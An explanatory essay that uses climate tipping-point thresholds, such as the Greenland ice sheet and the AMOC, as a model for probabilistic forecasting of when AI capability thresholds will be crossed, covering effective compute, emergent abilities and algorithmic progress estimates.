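# Climate Tipping-Point Thresholds as a Model for Forecasting AI Capability Thresholds

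## How an unknown threshold and a rising input give a probability

A climate tipping point is a level of warming beyond which change in some large part of the Earth system sustains itself, even if the warming stops. Parts that may behave this way, such as ice sheets, ocean currents and rainforests, are called tipping elements. Nobody knows exactly where any of these tipping points lies, so climate scientists give each one a range of temperatures and estimate how likely a given course of emissions is to push warming past it. Some AI forecasters do much the same with computing power. They don't know how much an AI system would need before it could, for example, automate AI research, so they spread their probability over a range of amounts and estimate how soon computing power will grow to reach them.

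The Greenland ice sheet is the easiest climate case to picture. As its surface melts, it sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster. Past some level of global warming, this loop continues even if the warming stops. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, put that level at about 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a range from 0.8 to 3 °C. In an explainer with the same title, Armstrong McKay compares the process to pushing a ball up a seesaw. If the pushing stops before the pivot, the ball rolls back, but if it stops after the pivot, the ball carries on to the other end. Climate scientists call crossing the tipping point "triggering". It commits the ice sheet to a loss that would take between 1,000 and 15,000 years, so people alive at the time might not see it happen.

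An AI model learns a task through training, which Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes as trial and error on a massive scale. He notes that bigger models and harder tasks make training more expensive. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

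A raw count of operations doesn't account for better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may do as much as ten with 2020 software. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. For AI, the question is then how much effective compute a stated capability needs.

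Both problems have the same four parts. The control variable is the quantity that rises, which is global warming in the climate case and effective compute in the AI case. The threshold is the level of that quantity at which the ice loss becomes committed or the capability becomes possible. The threshold distribution describes how likely the threshold is to lie at different levels, and the trajectory is the control variable's path over time.

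### The formula

Write Θ for the unknown threshold and M(t) for the highest level that the control variable has reached by time t. The world has crossed the threshold by time t exactly when M(t) is at least as large as Θ, so

P(crossed by t) = P(M(t) ≥ Θ).

To get a number out of this, let F be the cumulative distribution of the threshold: F(m) is the probability that Θ lies at or below the level m. If the trajectory is known, the answer is just F(M(t)), the height of the curve at the highest level reached so far. If the trajectory is uncertain as well, the answer is the average of F(M(t)) over all the possible trajectories, each weighted by its probability:

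P(crossed by t) = E[F(M(t))].

The second version assumes that the threshold and the trajectory are independent, so knowing one would not help a forecaster estimate the other. This seems a reasonable start for Greenland, since the number of coal plants the world builds doesn't affect the temperature at which the ice tips. The assumption is weaker for AI, because if investors put in more money when a capability looked close, the growth of compute would depend on where the threshold lay, and a simple average would be wrong.

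### Greenland with numbers

Applying the formula to Greenland requires turning "about 1.5 °C, range 0.8 to 3" into a probability distribution. In *High probability of triggering climate tipping points under current policies*, Deutloff, Held and Lenton (2025) treated the lowest, central and highest estimates for each of 16 tipping points as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of its threshold, then looked for the distribution that fitted best. For eight of the 16, the best fit was a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the threshold follows a bell curve.

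A log-normal suits the Greenland figures well. In degrees the range is lopsided (1.5 above the median, 0.7 below), but in ratios it is nearly even: 3 is twice 1.5, and 0.8 is a little over half of it. A median of 1.5 °C and a standard deviation of 0.40 in the natural logarithm give a 5–95% range of 0.78 to 2.9 °C, which is close enough. The cumulative distribution is then

F(m) = Φ( ln(m / 1.5) / 0.40 ),

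where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. For 2 °C of warming, ln(2 / 1.5) is 0.288. Dividing by 0.40 gives 0.72, and 76% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.72 standard deviations above its middle. So on these assumptions a world that reaches 2 °C has a 76% chance of having triggered the loss of the ice sheet. At 1.5 °C the chance is 50%, by construction. At 2.8 °C it is 94%.

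The last of these temperatures is the median warming for 2100 in Deutloff and colleagues' climate model under SSP2-4.5, the standard emissions scenario closest to current policies. They ran the model 5,000 times, out to 2500, with a different climate response and threshold in each run, and more than 90% of the runs triggered tipping of the Greenland ice sheet. Reading a single probability off a curve gives a similar result.

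Sebastian Bathiany of the Technical University of Munich told Tandon (2022), in *Global warming above 1.5C could trigger 'multiple' tipping points*, that nobody should read the published ranges as a "statistical assessment", because the uncertainties are still too large for quantitative statements. Deutloff and colleagues added the percentiles as an assumption, and the percentages depend on it. Gutiérrez-González, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Hysteresis of the Greenland ice sheet from the Last Glacial Maximum*, found a threshold between 1.5 and 2 °C, which fits the curve well. But Gizmodo's *Scientists Pinpoint Tipping Point for Greenland's Melting Ice Sheet* covers a model study that found a threshold of 3.4 °C. The log-normal above gives only a 2% chance of a threshold that high, so either that study is an outlier or the curve is too narrow at the top.

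Even so, the curve shows that when the location of a sharp threshold is unknown, the probability of crossing it rises gradually with warming. Between 1.5 and 2 °C, each extra tenth of a degree adds about five percentage points to that probability, and between 2 and 2.8 °C it adds about two. There is no level below which extra warming adds no risk. At today's warming of roughly 1.4 °C, the probability is already a little above 40%.

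The formula uses the highest level reached because a triggered tipping element does not recover when temperatures come back down. This overstates the risk from a brief overshoot. According to Armstrong McKay, warming would have to stay above Greenland's threshold for a few decades to trigger the collapse. Deutloff and colleagues therefore calculated two bounds. For the upper bound, they counted a tipping point as triggered the moment warming passed it, and for the lower bound, only if the average temperature between 2400 and 2500 was still above it. The bounds nearly coincide under SSP2-4.5, since the temperature never falls in most runs, but they differ widely under scenarios where warming peaks and then declines.

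Some climate economists use a rule with no fixed threshold. In *Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport* (2019), each year has its own chance of tipping, which grows with that year's temperature. The annual probability is 1 − exp(−ϱ · max(0, T − 1)), where T is the warming of the northern atmosphere in °C and ϱ sets how much each degree above 1 °C adds to the risk. If ϱ is 0.01 (an invented value) and warming holds steady at 2 °C, the chance of tipping is about 1% a year and reaches 39% over fifty years. With a fixed threshold, holding steady at 2 °C adds no further risk, because the world has either already crossed the threshold or won't cross it at that temperature. The fixed threshold is closer to how AI forecasters treat compute.

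### An AI capability with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the median estimate of the effective compute a capability needs is 10³⁴ FLOP, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. There is then roughly a two-thirds chance that the true requirement is within a factor of a thousand of 10³⁴. Suppose also that the largest training run today is 10²⁴ FLOP, ten orders of magnitude below the median.

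If effective compute grows 3-fold a year, it gains 0.48 orders of magnitude a year and reaches the median after about 21 years. If it grows 10-fold a year, it gains one order of magnitude a year and reaches the median after 10 years. The probability that it has crossed the threshold after t years is Φ((g·t − 10) / 3), where g is the orders of magnitude gained each year.

| Years from now | Crossed, at 3-fold a year | Crossed, at 10-fold a year |
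|---|---|---|
| 5 | under 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 4% | 50% |
| 15 | 17% | 95% |
| 20 | 44% | over 99% |
| 25 | 74% | over 99% |

The two columns share one threshold distribution. Everything that separates them comes from the speed of growth.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the two growth rates are equally likely. The chance of a crossing within ten years is then the average of 4% and 50%, or 27%. The formula averages the probabilities rather than the trajectories because averaging the trajectories first gives the wrong answer. The curve at the midpoint growth rate (0.74 orders of magnitude a year) gives 19%, which is too low because the fast rate raises the probability from there by more than the slow rate lowers it. Higher up the curve, the midpoint gives a probability that is too high. If Greenland faces an even chance of 1.5 or 2.8 °C of warming, the correct average is 72%, but the curve at the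 midpoint of 2.15 °C gives 82%.

The growth rates in the example are more realistic than they may seem. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the best-known forecast of this kind, reports that the forecast and Davidson's later extension of it both assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's more recent data, the rate is 10.7-fold, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year. With the invented threshold, the median crossing comes after 18 years at the assumed rate and just under 10 years at Epoch AI's rate. Using Epoch AI's numbers in Davidson's model moved its date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030.

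### From doubt about the threshold to doubt about the date

If the control variable rises from its present level m₀ at a steady speed of v per year, it will cross the threshold Θ in (Θ − m₀) / v years. If m₀ and v are known, only Θ is uncertain, so the uncertainty in the crossing time is the uncertainty in the threshold divided by v.

The uncertainty about when a threshold will be crossed depends on how wide the threshold's range is and how fast the input rises through it. The world is warming by about 0.25 °C a decade, so 1 °C of uncertainty about a tipping point becomes 40 years of uncertainty about the date. Greenland's range of 0.8 to 3 °C spans 88 years at that rate. If effective compute grows 10-fold a year, three orders of magnitude of uncertainty become only three years, even though a factor of a thousand sounds like far more uncertainty than one degree. The middle 90% of the invented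 AI threshold's distribution covers almost ten orders of magnitude, or about ten years at the same growth rate.

A poor estimate of a compute threshold can therefore still give a usable forecast, provided the speed is right. An error in the speed matters more the further there is to go. With ten orders of magnitude left, the choice between 3-fold and 10-fold growth a year shifts the median by 11 years, far more than the three years that come from doubt about the threshold at the faster rate. Forecasters disagree about the speed. The usual estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about 3-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, puts the figure for 2023 to 2025 at 16- to 60-fold a year. That is the rate for matching a level that an earlier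 model had reached, and it may not carry over to capabilities that no model has yet. If it did, even the low end, combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute, would mean that three orders of magnitude of doubt about the threshold added less than two years of doubt about the date.

The division also requires a control variable that keeps rising. If warming peaks at 2 °C, the Greenland curve gives a 24% chance that the world never crosses the threshold, so that part of the distribution has no date. Climate scientists can reasonably ask whether a scenario triggers a tipping point without specifying the year. AI forecasters mostly ask when a capability will arrive, which assumes that compute will keep growing until it is enough.

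### Who has used the method

Deutloff and colleagues applied the climate version to all 16 tipping points and five emissions scenarios. The main AI example is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the subject of the retrospective. "TAI" means transformative AI, or AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to build a distribution over the training compute TAI would need with 2020 algorithms. For the hypotheses with the most weight, the medians run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, so the invented figure of 10³⁴ falls in the middle of their range. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes the other half of the model, which estimates when that much compute will be available from forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency.

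Although the two versions share a formula, Karnofsky trusted Cotra's less than climate modelling, which many experts have worked on for decades. He still thought Cotra's was the best method available for its question. A practice from climate science is useful to AI forecasters only where the parts it relies on match parts of the AI version. One difference is that an ice sheet past its threshold will melt whatever anyone does next, while a capability past its threshold still needs somebody to train the model.

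## What counts as a threshold in the climate and in AI

Armstrong McKay and colleagues call a change in part of the climate system a tipping point if it becomes self-perpetuating beyond some level of warming and has substantial and widespread impacts. An ice sheet past its threshold, for example, keeps melting because the melting causes more melting. Many large and worrying changes are not self-perpetuating, so they don't count as tipping points under this definition.

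### The climate definition

Self-perpetuation comes from feedback, a loop in which a change causes more of the same change. Most such loops amplify a change somewhat and then run out. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, give the condition for one that doesn't. If Δx(t) is the change made on one trip around the loop, the next trip adds

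Δx(t + 1) = g · Δx(t),

where g is the loop gain. With a gain of 0.5, one unit of change causes another half unit, then a quarter, and the total settles at 1 / (1 − g), or two units. With a gain of one or more, the total never settles. The change continues until something else stops it, even if the original push has ended.

A warming threshold exists if warming can raise a feedback loop's gain to one. Armstrong McKay and colleagues call a loop that never gets that strong a "threshold-free feedback". Such a loop amplifies the change at every temperature but never makes it self-sustaining.

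They also require a large area to tip at roughly the same temperature. A tipping element has to be about 1,000 km across, and near the threshold a temperature change of about 0.2 °C, no bigger than natural variability, must be enough to change its future. Methane hydrates (methane locked in ice under the seabed) don't qualify because patches between a metre and a kilometre wide can each tip at different temperatures, so the total effect stays roughly proportional to the warming. Permafrost appears in all the categories. Its gradual thaw is a threshold-free feedback, its abrupt thaw is a regional tipping point at about 1.5 °C, and its collapse is a global one at about 4 °C.

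The impact requirement also includes numbers. A tipping element counts as global if, for instance, losing it would change the world's temperature by more than 0.1 °C. It counts as regional if losing it would affect more than about 100 million people, or if it has great value as a unique feature of the Earth. Nine elements qualified as global and seven as regional.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines a tipping point as "a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganizes ...". This definition doesn't mention feedback, and it treats abruptness and irreversibility as typical signs rather than requirements. Armstrong McKay and colleagues complain that the IPCC never specifies what counts as reorganising. As a result, the IPCC's table of candidate tipping points includes irreversible changes in ocean temperature, which have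 no clear critical threshold.

The feedback requirement excludes Arctic summer sea ice, which Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, describe as the first climate tipping point proposed in the scientific literature. Losing ice does cause further warming, because ice reflects sunlight and the dark water under it absorbs it. Abrams and colleagues report that 1 °C of Arctic warming removes about 2.5 million km² of ice, which adds another 0.3 to 0.5 °C of regional warming. If that is the loop gain, the original degree grows to between about 1.4 and 2 °C and stops there. The ice has declined in step with cumulative emissions. Models project occasional ice-free Septembers above 1.5 °C of global warming, common ones beyond 2 °C and permanent ones at about 3 °C, with no point after which the loss would continue by itself. Armstrong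 McKay and colleagues therefore removed summer sea ice from the list of tipping points. They kept winter sea ice, which collapses abruptly in some models, with a threshold of about 6.3 °C.

Ice sheets are the reverse case, with a strong feedback and very slow change. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level. Where that ground slopes down inland, a retreating edge reaches thicker ice, which flows out faster and drives further retreat. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold for collapse at about 1.5 °C of warming and estimate that the collapse would take about 2,000 years. Some researchers require a tipping point to be abrupt, which excludes ice sheets. Armstrong McKay and colleagues include them because crossing the threshold commits the ice to being lost, however long that takes. This meant extending the time horizon of an earlier definition from about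 1,000 years to about 10,000. They describe that horizon as ethical, so even this list of natural thresholds depends partly on how much people care about the distant future.

### Jumps in ability

People in AI use "threshold" to mean at least three things: a sudden jump in what models can do as they grow, a line that people draw on a smooth curve because decisions depend on it, and a point where AI progress becomes self-reinforcing.

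Sudden jumps in AI capability have caused a long dispute. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Small versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of training compute, but a version trained with 2 × 10²² FLOP did far better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 10²³ FLOP. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of such cases and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted them. This would be the hardest kind of threshold to forecast, because the change is sharp and smaller models show no sign of it.

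Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created the jumps. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text. If it gets each token right with probability p, and an answer of L tokens earns credit only when every token is right, its score is about p^L. For a five-token answer, as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, so steady improvement looks like a leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

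Wei and colleagues had already noticed that a smoother measure improves while the test score stays flat, but they objected that this improvement didn't show at what scale the score would rise. The objection is fair because people usually care whether the whole answer is right.

Later experiments suggest that each side was partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At each size they trained hundreds of models that differed only in their seed, the random starting point of training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that couldn't. The groups remained under a continuous measure of error, so the jumps weren't just an artefact of scoring. But the share of successful models rose gradually with size. A chart with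 one model per size shows a leap wherever a successful run follows a failed one. No model succeeded below a certain size, but that size was well below the one at which most did.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in language models trained on ordinary text. They studied ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Models gained the skill just as they learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a version of the model saved shortly before the jump gave it most of the ability.

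If a jump in capability has a mechanism, researchers can watch for that mechanism. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that in 30 small language models with identical settings, the appearance of one internal component predicted when a particular skill would follow. The rank correlation was 0.977, and the component typically appeared about 15% of a training run before the skill. This method works only for skills whose precursors researchers already know, and nobody has a list of precursors for automating AI research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

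### Drawn lines and self-feeding progress

A capability threshold is a level of ability that people single out because decisions depend on it. Ability doesn't have to jump at that level. For example, the research organisation METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, which has grown roughly exponentially. An exponential curve has no special point at one month, but if a government decided that models able to do a month of skilled work need stricter rules, a month would be a capability threshold.

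Climate policy also has lines like this. Kopp and colleagues point out that governments chose the 1.5 and 2 °C goals of the Paris Agreement largely because of evidence of economic harm and the goals' meaning to society. The researchers worry that talk of tipping points leads people to mistake these policy benchmarks for properties of the climate.

Self-feeding progress is a different idea. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligent AI would kill everyone, explains it with nuclear fission. Adding a little uranium smoothly raises the number of new neutrons per neutron from just below one to just above one, and a reaction that would have died out runs away instead. AI systems that build smarter AI systems might cross a similar point. The number of new neutrons per neutron is the loop gain,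 and whether the loop gain exceeds one is also what separates the Greenland ice sheet from summer sea ice.

Of the three kinds of AI threshold, only self-feeding progress could meet the climate definition. A jump in ability has something like a threshold but no feedback, because the next model doesn't get better by itself if developers stop adding compute. Being able to complete a month-long task isn't a tipping point, just as 2 °C of warming isn't. AI that improves AI would have the feedback, the threshold and presumably the impact, but only if the gain reaches one, meaning that each improvement leads to another at least as large. With a lower gain, it would speed up research but progress would not become self-sustaining, making it a feedback without a threshold, like the loss of summer sea ice.

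The website's main evidence that intelligence has such thresholds is that human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and otherwise similar, yet only humans went to the moon. This single case shows that a modest change in size can accompany an enormous difference in results, but it doesn't show that any feedback loop had a gain above one. The website also says that people have "no idea where the thresholds are".

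A change in AI could count as persistent, one of the three requirements Abrams and colleagues set for a tipping point, even if it isn't committed in the way that melting is because people could always switch the computers off. They count the collapse of a power grid as a tipping point even though repair crews can restore it, because the grid won't restore itself. Their requirement of a sharp threshold is a harder test for AI. They rule out smartphones, which had network effects and locked their users in, because adoption had no such threshold, and AI progress could turn out the same way.

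People defined the threshold for "transformative AI" in Cotra's forecast. Forecasters can still borrow the formula for crossing a threshold, but not the physics that justifies a sharp threshold for Greenland.

### When the same push gives different results

Even in the climate, some tipping elements may not have a single threshold. The main example is the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the ocean currents that carry warm water north. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put its threshold at about 4 °C of global warming, with a range from 1.4 to 8 °C. Kopp and colleagues argue that it may be wrong to describe the AMOC as having a threshold. Scientists may not know where a threshold is, but if one exists, two worlds with the same emissions ought to end up on the same side of it.

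In *AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G*, Romanou, Rind and colleagues (2022) ran a NASA climate model ten times under the SSP2-4.5 emissions scenario, with identical greenhouse gases in every run. After 400 years, the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) was intact in eight runs and had shut down in two. The outcomes differed because of random variation in how sea ice moved and melted south-east of Greenland.

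Physicists distinguish two ways for a system to tip. *Potential Pitfalls in Visual Models of Tipping Points* (Dechert, Gurevich and Heusler, 2025) starts from the usual picture of a ball resting in a valley. The valley can flatten until it no longer holds the ball, which is tipping by bifurcation. Random shaking can also throw the ball over the ridge while the valley is still there, which is tipping by noise. The two combine, because it takes less shaking to throw the ball out of a shallower valley.

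How fast the fresh water increases also matters. In simulations from *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) that included no noise, the circulation collapsed once a very slowly rising inflow of fresh water passed 0.53 million cubic metres per second. When the inflow rose to only 0.39 million over 200 years and the model included noise, the circulation still collapsed in 21% of runs.

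Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2025), in *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, found that chance matters mainly under intermediate emissions. In their simplified climate model, the circulation survived under low emissions and collapsed in every run under high emissions. Under the intermediate scenario, SSP2-4.5, it collapsed in some of the ten runs and survived in others. Their explanation is that the strong circulation stops being stable at a certain CO₂ level but can linger for centuries before it collapses, and small differences between runs decide how long. They call the range where this happens a "tipping window". On this account, stability still ends at a definite level, but that level doesn't determine whether the circulation collapses if the climate passes through the window and comes back.

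Cini, Zappa and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-shaped hysteresis cycles of the AMOC under increasing CO2 forcing*, go further and suggest that there may be no single critical CO₂ level. They raised CO₂ slowly, by 0.2 parts per million (ppm) a year, in three runs. The circulation collapsed between 550 and 700 ppm, so the earliest and latest collapses were more than 750 years apart. In one run it recovered at a higher CO₂ level than it had collapsed at, which no fixed threshold can explain. But there were only three runs, and they used the same simplified model as Börner and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

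In *Quantifying risk of a noise-induced AMOC collapse*, Chapman, Ashwin and colleagues (2024) fitted a simple model to the natural variability in four climate models. They found that noise alone was unlikely to cause a collapse while the circulation was far from bifurcation, but that the risk grew as outside forcing brought it closer.

If the NASA model were a perfect copy of the Earth, a climate scientist who knew everything in it except the exact weather would still have to put the chance of AMOC collapse under SSP2-4.5 at about 20%. That figure is rough, because two collapses in ten runs are compatible with anything from about 3% to 56%. Better research should push the probability for Greenland towards zero or one, but for the AMOC it may only give a better estimate of the odds.

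Inside a tipping window, noise can cause tipping even at a steady temperature, so the cumulative chance of tipping grows with each additional century. The economists' rule that each year has its own chance of tipping may therefore suit the AMOC better than it suits Greenland.

In AI, two models with the same training compute can also differ by chance, as the experiments with seeds show. But chance has a different effect on AI thresholds because there are many training runs and only one Atlantic. If a run of a given size has a 20% chance of producing some ability, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of producing it at least once. One success is enough to cross a capability threshold, because the threshold is the point at which the ability becomes possible. Chance therefore shifts AI thresholds towards the low end of the window. The effect is weaker for the largest runs, which cost too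 much to repeat ten times, though a developer whose run fails can try a different recipe.

The training recipe probably matters more than luck. Zhao and colleagues took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When the questions made up 5% of the training data, nearly every copy failed to answer in the right format. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored at least as well as random guessing. A model three times the size needed a much smaller share of questions. So the thresholds in model size and training data depend on each other.

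Abrams and colleagues make the same point about the Amazon, which might survive 50% deforestation in one climate and collapse at 20% in another. They describe such thresholds as surfaces rather than points. For AI, the surface keeps moving as people find better methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best scores attainable with a given amount of training compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six tests, the limits fitted to earlier models held up well for later ones. In mathematics, the score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising, so a 2023 estimate of the compute needed for a certain score would soon have been too high.

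### Whether a drawn line can have a distribution

The best argument for putting a probability distribution over a threshold that people chose, rather than one set by nature, is that the threshold is separate from the compute needed to reach it. People choose a month-long task as the threshold, but they don't choose how much compute a model needs to complete one. Nobody knows that amount yet, so a forecaster can be uncertain about it in the same way that a glaciologist is uncertain about the Greenland ice sheet. Similarly, diplomats chose 2 °C, and it still makes sense to ask when the world will reach it.

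Natural thresholds also depend on more human choices than they appear to. The climate definition's figures of 0.1 °C, 100 million people and 10,000 years could all have been different. So could the cutoff chosen by Chapman and colleagues, who count the AMOC as collapsed when its average flow over a decade falls below 5 million cubic metres per second.

The strongest objection is that these choices barely affect the threshold for the AMOC but largely determine the one for AI. In Börner and colleagues' model, the circulation carries about 16 million cubic metres per second in its strong state and less than 2 million at northern latitudes in its weak one. A collapse passes through both 6 million and 5 million, so either cut-off gives nearly the same threshold. If AI ability rises smoothly, it has no such gap, and changing the cut-off from month-long tasks to two-month tasks moves the threshold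 by the amount of compute needed to double task length.

This causes trouble when the line is vague. If ten experts each give a distribution for "automating AI research", one may be thinking of a model that writes all the code and another of a laboratory with no human staff. Part of the spread in their answers then comes from different definitions, and no experiment on AI models will reduce that part. Policymakers also learn less from a crossing. Near Greenland's threshold, slightly more warming determines whether the ice sheet is eventually lost, whereas a model just past the one-month line is hardly different from one just short of it.

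The case for seems right about the probabilities, provided that a test can settle whether a model has passed the threshold, but the case against seems right about their use. A policymaker concerned with Greenland mostly needs to know the probability of crossing its threshold. For an AI threshold that people have chosen, separate estimates for a week, a month and a year of work would be more useful, because the risk keeps growing with the length of work a model can do.

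## What the thresholds are measured in: warming and effective compute

Forecasters need a scale for stating a threshold, whether nature or people set it. Armstrong McKay and colleagues state all 16 climate tipping points in terms of the rise in global mean surface temperature since pre-industrial times. Coral reefs and ocean currents have little in common physically, but because their thresholds are on the same scale, forecasters can estimate the chance of either tipping from one projection of warming.

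Thermometers measure temperature directly. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, an essay on why AI is hard to measure, that one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter. In 2022, Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the warming so far at about 1.1 °C. It is now roughly 1.4 °C. Because the unit is fixed, we can see that the world has moved closer to Greenland's threshold of about 1.5 °C without restating the threshold.

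### What else pushes a tipping element

Ice sheets and forests respond to local conditions rather than to the global average temperature. Warmer ocean water drives back the West Antarctic ice sheet, and warmer Arctic air thaws the permafrost, so researchers have to convert local thresholds into levels of global warming. When Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate what could make permafrost collapse, for example, they treat rapid regional warming of more than 9 °C as equivalent to about 5 °C globally. If the Arctic warmed less per degree of global warming than they assume, the global threshold would be higher, even though the soil itself had not changed.

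Tipping points can depend on more than temperature. The Amazon's estimated threshold of about 3.5 °C, with a range from 2 to 6 °C, doesn't account for deforestation. Trees recycle about a third of the basin's rain by returning water to the air, so felling them dries out the remaining forest, as warming does. Early studies projected widespread dieback at either 3 to 4 °C of warming or about 40% deforestation. When warming and deforestation combine, 20 to 25% deforestation might be enough, and people have cleared about 17% since the 1970s. The true temperature threshold is probably already below 3.5 °C, and it falls further as people clear more forest.

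For the AMOC, the missing influence is meltwater. The circulation depends on dense, salty water sinking in the north, and fresh water makes the surface water lighter. The main climate models leave out the fresh water from Greenland's rapid melting, which is one reason Armstrong McKay and colleagues think the models make the AMOC look too stable. Warming causes this melting, but temperature is a poor guide to the amount of meltwater because ice melts slowly. A world that has just reached 2 °C will have released much less meltwater than one that has been at 2 °C for two centuries.

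The speed of warming can also matter. Carbon-rich permafrost produces its own heat as it decomposes, and sufficiently fast warming could cause runaway decomposition, which researchers call the "compost bomb" instability. Corals may adapt if the sea warms slowly enough. Dieback at the southern edge of the boreal forest may also depend on the rate. The formula for crossing a threshold uses only the highest temperature reached, so it gives the same result whether the world takes 50 years or 500 to get there.

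In each of these cases, the neglected influence makes tipping more likely, so thresholds stated only in temperature are more likely to be too high than too low, at least for the Amazon and the AMOC.

### Correcting compute for better algorithms

A developer who knows which chips it used, and for how long, can count the FLOP in a training run fairly accurately. The correction for better algorithms is much harder to measure. Effective compute is

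E = C × A,

where C is the number of FLOP in the training run and A is the algorithmic gain since a reference year. To find A, researchers choose a result, such as a certain score on a test. They divide the compute that the reference year's best algorithm needs for that result by the compute that the newer algorithm needs. In the reference year itself, A is one.

The best-known early measurement is from a 2020 study, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes by quoting Cotra at length. Hernandez and Brown took six leading image-recognition programs, published between 2012 and 2019, and trained each until it performed as well as AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. With 2012 as the reference year, A is therefore 44 for EfficientNet-B0, and training it with 10²⁰ FLOP gives an effective compute of 4.4 × 10²¹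 FLOP.

A 44-fold reduction over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year. Other kinds of software had improved at similar rates. On the same hardware, the time commercial programs took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. A review of six other fields suggested that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 13 to 36 months.

Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress for transformative AI because large groups of researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, but not on a system that doesn't exist yet. Algorithms for language models then improved much faster than Cotra had assumed, and this was the largest source of error in the forecast.

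### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI estimates that A grows about 3-fold a year for language models, which is hard to reconcile with MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. Over those two years, A would grow about 9-fold at Epoch AI's rate and 256- to 3,600-fold at MIRI's, a difference of 1.5 to 2.6 orders of magnitude. That difference is a better guide to the uncertainty than the error range around either estimate.

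Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies by about a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Researchers had already found most of the easy ways to reduce the compute needed to recognise photographs at AlexNet's level, but much room for improvement remained at the frontier of AI.

How much compute better algorithms save also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extrapolates from experiments to estimate that two changes, both of which save more compute in larger runs, account for 88% of the total gain between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They also found a better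 balance between model size and the amount of training text. If the total gain were 10,000-fold (an invented figure), these two changes would supply about 3,300-fold, and all other discoveries from those years would multiply that by about three.

This is awkward for the formula because it makes A depend on C. Suppose a new algorithm cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that factor doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, reaching 128 at 10²⁴. A university group testing the algorithm on small models and a company using it on large ones would report very different gains. The company's measured gain would keep rising as its training runs grew, even if nobody invented anything new. A forecaster who projected A and C separately would therefore make a mistake. If spending on chips levelled off, much of the apparent progress in algorithms might stop too.

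There isn't enough data to settle how strong this effect is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress in two ways. It groups models of similar ability and looks for those that needed less compute than any before them. It also groups models with similar compute and measures how quickly their ability rises. But the available models don't cover a wide enough range of training compute to test whether progress depends on scale.

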